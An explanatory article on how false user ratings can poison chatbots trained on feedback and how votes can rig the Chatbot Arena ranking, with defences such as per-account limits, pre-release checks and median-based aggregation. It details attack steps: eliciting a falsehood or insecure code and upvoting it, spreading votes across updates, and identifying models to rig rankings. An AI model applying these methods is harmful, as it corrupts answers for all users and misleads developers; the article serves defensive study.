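Other chatbot developers could adopt much of Cursor's process. The developer of any large assistant can record follow-up messages, train on recent conversations, run automatic tests and release a checkpoint. One of Cursor's measures, the share of users who send a dissatisfied follow-up, applies directly to chat.

Users accept or reject nearly every suggestion that Tab shows, while Meta AI users leave a heart on only 0.1% of messages. If users accept 30% of suggestions, an A/B test needs about 3,800 suggestions per version to detect a 10% relative change in the acceptance rate. Detecting the same relative change in the rate of hearts takes about 1.6 million prompts per version.

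Programmers can also test code quickly. A compiler rejects some errors within seconds, automated tests find others, and the user can see whether the program does what they wanted. These checks are incomplete, but they don't depend on whether the user likes the answer. People can also check a chatbot's answer to a factual question, with more effort, but they have no comparable test for advice about a marriage or a career.

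Silence is also harder to interpret in chat. Someone who leaves an edit in a project and keeps building on it probably found it useful, but someone who stops talking to a chatbot may have found what they needed or given up. Penalising the chatbot for every complaint could teach it to give vague answers that nobody can object to, a problem similar to Composer's needless questions.

Chatbot developers could therefore start with requests whose results can be checked, such as code, calculations or bookings. They would still have to test for side effects in other conversations, because the same model handles those too. Cursor had a narrower product to check when it introduced real-time training.

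Neither of Cursor's posts about training on live reactions discusses malicious users. Someone who wanted to spread insecure code could repeatedly accept it and leave it in a project, and the training system might count this as success. Cursor doesn't say in the posts how much a single account can influence an update, or whether the tests before each release look for code that an attacker has promoted.

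## False votes: how a few users can change answers for everyone

If a chatbot learns from ratings, a user may be able to teach it a falsehood without access to the developer's computers. In experiments by Hilel and colleagues, such an attack strongly affected a small model's answers on multiple-choice tests. The effect was usually weak when the model wrote out its answers, except when the attacker promoted insecure code.

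Fast updates may make such attacks easier, because a burst of false votes makes up more of a small batch of data than of a large one. However, the number of false votes may matter more than their share, which would limit this effect.

### How a vote can teach a false claim

Each training example consists of a user's prompt, the model's response and the user's rating. An attacker who wants the model to describe an invented animal as real therefore can't write the answer that the model will train on.

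The attacker can still influence that answer. Models follow instructions, and people have ordinary reasons to ask for false statements, for example in a story or a game. An attacker can get the model to make the false claim some of the time, then give those responses a thumbs-up and the truthful ones a thumbs-down. Training on these ratings with a method such as KTO makes the false claim more likely and the true one less likely.

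This first step also works on more capable models. GPT-5 produced the false statement in 43% of 150 attempts, but Hilel and colleagues could not test whether votes would then have changed its weights.

To affect other people, the change has to spread from the attacker's unusual prompts to ordinary questions. This can happen because a model uses the same weights for every prompt. An adjustment that makes a sentence about the animal more likely in one conversation also tends to make it more likely in related ones, such as when someone asks what the animal is. Developers rely on the same effect when they train on honest feedback, because they want a complaint about one rambling answer to shorten other answers too.

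### What the votes changed

Hilel and colleagues mainly used Zephyr-7B-beta, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They mixed the attacker's examples with ratings from a public research dataset, which stood in for honest feedback. In the main experiments, 200 of the 2,000 examples came from the attacker. They then tested the model without the attacker's prompts, either by offering it a true and a false answer or by letting it respond freely.

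| What the attacker promoted | False or insecure answer chosen from two | False or insecure answer given freely |
|---|---|---|
| An invented animal | 51–65%, up from 5% | 11%, with much more training data |
| False financial news | 81%, up from 34% | 8%, with much more training data |
| Insecure code | 53% | 60% |

The 51% and 65% figures for the invented animal come from two versions of the attack. Random choice would give 50%, so the weaker version left the model close to chance and only the stronger one made it favour the falsehood. Both results are still large changes for a model that had chosen correctly 95% of the time.

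The researchers also tested an attacker who could write the responses directly. The model then chose the falsehood in 97% of the two-choice questions and stated it in 93% of its free answers. Limiting users to prompts and votes therefore gave considerable protection, especially for free answers. Under that limit, the model reverted to its original knowledge when it answered freely about the animal or the news, with up to 5,000 training examples and up to 40% of them poisoned. In a preliminary run with 10,000 examples, half of them poisoned, 16% of its free answers were false.

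The result was different for insecure code. The attacker promoted code that skips a check on a website's identity, which could let someone intercept the data, and 200 poisoned examples were enough to make this flaw appear in 60% of the model's free answers. Hilel and colleagues suggest that the model already knew this way of writing code, so training only had to make it more common, whereas a new fact has to displace existing knowledge. They tested only one flaw, but this result is the most worrying because it came from the more realistic test.

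Scores on TinyMMLU, a short test covering many academic subjects, stayed at around 60% after the attack about the invented animal. A developer who checked only for a loss of general ability would therefore have missed the attack and released the poisoned model.

### Does honest feedback dilute the false votes?

In the 2025 version of the paper, the model chose false financial news 85% of the time after training on 1,000 poisoned and 2,000 honest examples. Raising the number of honest examples to 10,000 cut the poisoned share from 33% to 9%, but the model still chose false news 73% of the time. If the baseline is 34%, the additional honest examples removed only about a quarter of the attack's effect.

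The 2026 workshop version also reports the 73% result but describes the mixture as one poisoned example for every 100 honest ones. At that ratio, the attack would need about 100 false votes instead of 1,000, which would make it much easier to carry out. Until the researchers resolve this discrepancy, 1,000 is the safer figure to use.

Hilel and colleagues conclude that an attack's success depends mainly on the number of poisoned examples. They suggest that these examples all push the weights in the same direction, while honest ratings on other subjects push in unrelated directions and so don't cancel the effect. They also cite Alexandra Souly and colleagues, who found in 2025 that when an attacker poisoned a model's training text, the number of malicious documents mattered more than their share.

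This explanation also implies that honest feedback should help only when it contradicts the attacker's false claim. A thumbs-up for a recipe, for example, does nothing to correct a false claim about a company. The honest examples in the experiment came from a general dataset, so probably few of them contradicted the attacker. In a real product, honest feedback would probably protect a popular subject more than it did in the experiment, but it might not protect an obscure one at all.

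### How a real product differs

The simulation had no account checks, and every false vote went into the training data. A company might use only a sample of its ratings or discard those from suspicious accounts. Hilel and colleagues acknowledge that commercial systems may have safeguards they could not examine.

When the researchers replaced KTO with DPO, which learns from pairs of responses, the poisoned answers appeared in 11% of two-choice tests and 5% of free answers. That 11% is far below the 65% under KTO, although the researchers call the effects comparable. The weakness is therefore not unique to KTO, but its size may depend heavily on the training method.

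They did not test training through a reward model, which is how Meta used hearts. False votes would first have to change the reward model, and the chatbot would have to produce the false claim during training for the reward to reinforce it. Earlier researchers had poisoned reward models, but their attackers could usually write the responses as well as rate them. It is still unclear how well votes alone would work in such a system.

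Hilel and colleagues report no confirmed attack of this kind on a deployed chatbot, and neither do the companies that have described training on user feedback, including Meta, OpenAI and Cursor. Tay is the best-known suspected case, but Microsoft never published evidence that users had changed Tay's weights. An attack could go unrecognised, because a planted falsehood looks like any other mistake a chatbot makes. Hilel and colleagues say they have told major developers about the weakness.

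### A burst of 1,000 false votes

The update schedule might matter. Suppose a product receives 100,000 honest ratings a day, and an attacker adds 1,000 false votes in a single burst. One developer trains on five hours of ratings at a time, and another trains on four weeks at a time.

| | Five-hour batch | Four-week batch |
|---|---|---|
| Honest ratings | 20,833 | 2,800,000 |
| False votes | 1,000 | 1,000 |
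| False votes as a share of all ratings | 4.6% | 0.04% |
| Honest ratings on the attacked subject, if it accounts for 1 in 1,000 | 21 | 2,800 |
| Honest ratings on the attacked subject, if it accounts for 1 in 1 million | 0 | 3 |

If an attack's success depends on the share of false votes, the slow schedule looks more than a hundred times safer, because the attacker would need about 134,000 false votes to make up 4.6% of the four-week batch. But waiting gives much less protection if success depends on the number of false votes. The experiments don't show which is true for this example, because even on the workshop version's figures, the poisoned share in the diluted run was about 1%, far above the 0.04% here.

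The last two rows are probably a better guide than the overall share. Waiting makes a real difference on the more popular subject, where the attacker outnumbers honest users by nearly 50 to 1 in the short batch but is outnumbered in the long one. On the obscure subject, four weeks of feedback include only about three honest ratings, so the attacker dominates on either schedule.

An attacker could also spread the votes out instead of casting them in a burst. Four weeks contain about 134 five-hour updates, so the attacker could cast seven or eight votes in each, a 0.04% share every time, as in the long batch. The effects could still build up because each update starts from the weights the last one produced. The usual penalty for drifting from the old model may not prevent this if the developer measures drift only from the latest checkpoint, since every update then allows a little more. Hilel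 and colleagues trained on one fixed set of examples at a time, so they did not measure how the effects of such small shares add up over successive updates.

Fast updates also help attackers learn what works. Someone who votes on Monday morning could ask the chatbot about the subject that evening and try another approach if its answers have not changed. If updates come every four weeks, the attacker may have to wait that long to see whether the votes had any effect, and by then the developer may have changed the training method.

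Fast updates also help the developer respond. After finding a planted falsehood, a company with a five-hour cycle can remove the votes, retrain and release a corrected model on the same day. It can also roll back to an earlier checkpoint. If the attack happened in one burst ten days ago and the company has released 48 checkpoints since, it could find the first bad one in about six tests by repeatedly testing the middle checkpoint and discarding the half that cannot contain it.

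This advantage is smaller than it seems. A company with a slow cycle can also restore old weights quickly, as OpenAI did in April 2025. Rolling back ten days also loses what the model learned from honest users in that time, unless the company retrains on their ratings. And someone has to notice the falsehood first, which could take months if the subject is obscure.

Some attacks need to last only a few hours. The security vendor blog post *Will prediction markets turn your platform into a bot target*, from Castle, describes a song that briefly reached the top of Spotify's US chart in June 2026. Spotify later removed more than 500,000 artificial streams and moved the song down to fourth place, but the betting site Kalshi had already paid out on the original result. Nobody has shown that the streams were connected to the bets. False financial news in a chatbot could similarly affect decisions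 before the developer corrected it.

### Rigging the Chatbot Arena ranking

Researchers have studied dishonest voting in more detail on Chatbot Arena, the model-comparison site now called Arena. Visitors choose between two answers and learn which models wrote them only after voting. The votes produce a ranking and do not directly change any model.

Developers have a motive to interfere because a high ranking is good publicity, and outsiders now have a motive too. Castle cites a bet on the site Polymarket about which company will lead Arena's text ranking at noon on 31 December 2026.

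To rig the ranking, an attacker has to work out which model wrote each answer. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) found that a simple program that looked mainly at word counts could do this with more than 95% accuracy for most models. The researchers then added false votes to a copy of the site's 1.7 million historical votes, voting for the chosen model whenever the program recognised it.

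| Change in rank | False votes | Prompts submitted |
|---|---|---|
| From 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
| From 5th to 4th | 322 | 18,000 |
| From 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| From 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

The attacker has to submit many more prompts than votes because the site picks models at random, and each one appears in less than 2% of comparisons.

Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, found that an attacker can also help a target model by voting in comparisons that don't include it. Arena calculates its ratings from all votes together, with the same formula that reward models use for paired preferences. A vote between two other models changes their ratings, which in turn changes how much the target's past wins and losses against them count. The attacker can therefore choose whichever vote helps the target most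 in each of these comparisons.

An attacker can raise a target model's rank more by also rigging votes in comparisons between other models. With 20,000 rigged comparisons, this strategy raised models by about ten places on average, compared with four when the attacker rigged only comparisons that included the target. It still raised a target by five or six places when none of the new comparisons included it. Min and colleagues report that a few hundred votes can be enough to improve a model's rank.

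These numbers resemble the hundreds or thousands of false votes in the experiments with Zephyr, but the tasks are different. Neighbouring models in a ranking may have nearly equal scores, so a tiny change can swap their positions. But changing a chatbot's answer to an ordinary question requires a change in its weights that carries over from one prompt to another.

Rigged votes could still reach training indirectly. Arena tests unreleased models and shares conversation data with their developers to help them improve the models. A developer who trained on this data would also have to consider whether the votes were honest.

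### What Arena did about it

No defence can stop an attacker with unlimited money, who could hire real people to vote. The researchers behind *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* therefore looked for ways to make an attack expensive. They estimated its cost as

accounts needed × price per account + actions × price per action + cost of the recognition program.

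Without any defences, an attacker would need only one account and would spend about $440, nearly all of it on the recognition program. Requiring people to log in makes each account more expensive, and limiting how often each account can vote means the attacker needs more accounts. CAPTCHAs, the puzzles or background checks that websites use to block bots, raise the price of each action.

Rejecting repeated prompts could have a larger effect. The recognition program works best on prompts the attacker has prepared, and preparing a new one costs about $2.20. If every prompt had to be new, the 206,000 prompts needed to move a model from fifth to first would cost about $450,000.

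The site adopted a weaker version of this rule. In its May 2025 policy, LMArena, as the site was then called, listed a filter for only the most overused prompts, roughly the top 0.1%. Other defences included automatic bot checks on every chat and vote, a daily limit on votes from each internet address, and detection of malicious users. The site also delayed publishing the ranking so that staff could deal with problems by hand. It planned to offer an optional login but had not yet introduced one.

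The site's April 2026 policy requires at least 1,000 votes before a model joins the ranking but no longer lists the security measures, so the 2025 experiments can't show how much an attack would cost today. In January 2025, the site's operators said they knew of no attempts to manipulate the ranking.

Detecting dishonest voters is difficult because they can imitate honest ones. One proposed test compares a person's votes with the usual pattern and flags voting that would be very unlikely from an honest user. It catches an attacker who votes at random whenever the target is absent, but not one who follows the public ranking then. In experiments by Min and colleagues, mixing in about 20% normal votes reduced the detection rate to 20%, while the attacker kept more than 85% of the gain in rank.

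The site could publish a slightly altered ranking so that an attacker who copied it would stand out, but honest visitors would then see a less accurate ranking. Another filter that Min and colleagues tested discards votes that strongly contradict past results. Their two attack strategies still raised the target by six or seven places at the filter's strictest setting, compared with nine or ten without it.

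### Protecting the training data

A chatbot developer can use many of the same defences and has some advantages over a ranking site. Attackers have no public ranking to imitate, and users can't easily find out which ratings the developer used. The developer also controls what a vote can do and can leave some ratings out of training.

Limiting each person's influence is an obvious first step. If only five ratings per account can enter a batch, an attacker needs 200 accounts to cast 1,000 false votes in one batch. But the developer has to apply the limit over a fixed period, however often the model changes. If the allowance renewed with each batch, and a new batch started every five hours, one account could contribute about 670 votes in four weeks, and two accounts could exceed 1,000.

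A developer can also give less weight to new accounts or count ratings only from paying customers. This makes attacks harder or more expensive but gives newcomers and free users less influence on the model. Castle warns that attackers can prepare accounts months in advance and give them normal-looking histories. A sudden burst of ratings on the same obscure subject may still show that seemingly unrelated accounts are coordinated.

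Developers can also check the conversations for signs that a rating is misleading. If a user has told the model what to say, a thumbs-up does not show that the statement is true. A developer could leave such ratings out of training, or use them only to judge whether the model followed instructions. But people also give honest ratings to stories and role-play, and an automatic filter might discard much of this feedback.

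Filtering by user, which Meta's researchers tried with simulated trolls, works poorly on subjects that only the attacker has rated. A developer could require ratings from enough unrelated accounts before letting them change factual answers on a subject, but this would also slow honest corrections of obscure errors.

Tests before release can catch some of what the filters miss, but general exams are not enough. A developer could ask both the old and new checkpoints ordinary questions about the subjects in the latest ratings. If only the new one described an unknown animal as real, a reviewer could look at the ratings behind the change. Security scanners could likewise check generated code for known flaws, even when no one suspects an attack.

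The developer should keep these test questions out of training so the model cannot learn the answers. With an update every few hours, people could not review every changed answer, so software would have to do most of the comparison. The software could hold back suspicious ratings and let the rest of the update proceed. The developer would then need to slow updates only for the subjects where a few votes could do the most damage.

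### Voting rules that reward honesty

A developer could try to combine votes in a way that gives people little reason to lie, instead of looking for dishonest voters. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) study this mathematically in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They call a training method strategyproof if no rater can get a model they like better by misreporting their preferences, whatever the other raters do.

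The existing methods examined are not strategyproof. In the worst case, a single rater can make the resulting model almost arbitrarily bad by exaggerating a preference. But with k raters, any strategyproof method can, in the worst case, deliver as little as 1/k of the benefit they would get from the best possible model.

The proof relies on a classic theorem about elections. A voting rule that never rewards lying must either always follow one particular voter or always choose between the same two options. The first kind can ignore everyone else's wishes, and the second can exclude the options people like best.

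Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore propose a compromise based on the median, the middle value when the values are sorted. Suppose five raters score how much detail they want in answers, and their honest scores are 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. The average and the median are both 4. If the last rater claims to want 60, the average rises to 14.8 but the median is still 4.

Their method estimates each rater's preferences separately, takes the median for each feature of a response, and chooses a model cautiously to allow for errors in the estimates. Under certain assumptions, a rater can gain only a little by lying. The limit on this gain is proportional to

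√(d / n),

where d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons each rater makes. With four times as many comparisons, the limit halves.

This arrangement suits a small group of paid raters better than the users of a chatbot. The guarantee on the model's quality includes an error term proportional to k × √(d / n), where k is the number of raters and n is the number of comparisons each one makes. To keep that term constant, n has to grow with the square of k. If the number of raters rises from 10 to 1,000, each would need to make 10,000 times as many comparisons. The real error may be smaller than this upper limit, but most users rate only a few responses, too few to estimate anyone's preferences well.

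A rule that rewards honesty also doesn't stop someone who sincerely wants a harmful result. An attacker who wants a chatbot to spread a false claim reports a true preference by voting for it. Using the median limits how far one account can move the result, but an attacker who controlled 501 of 1,000 accounts could decide the outcome alone.
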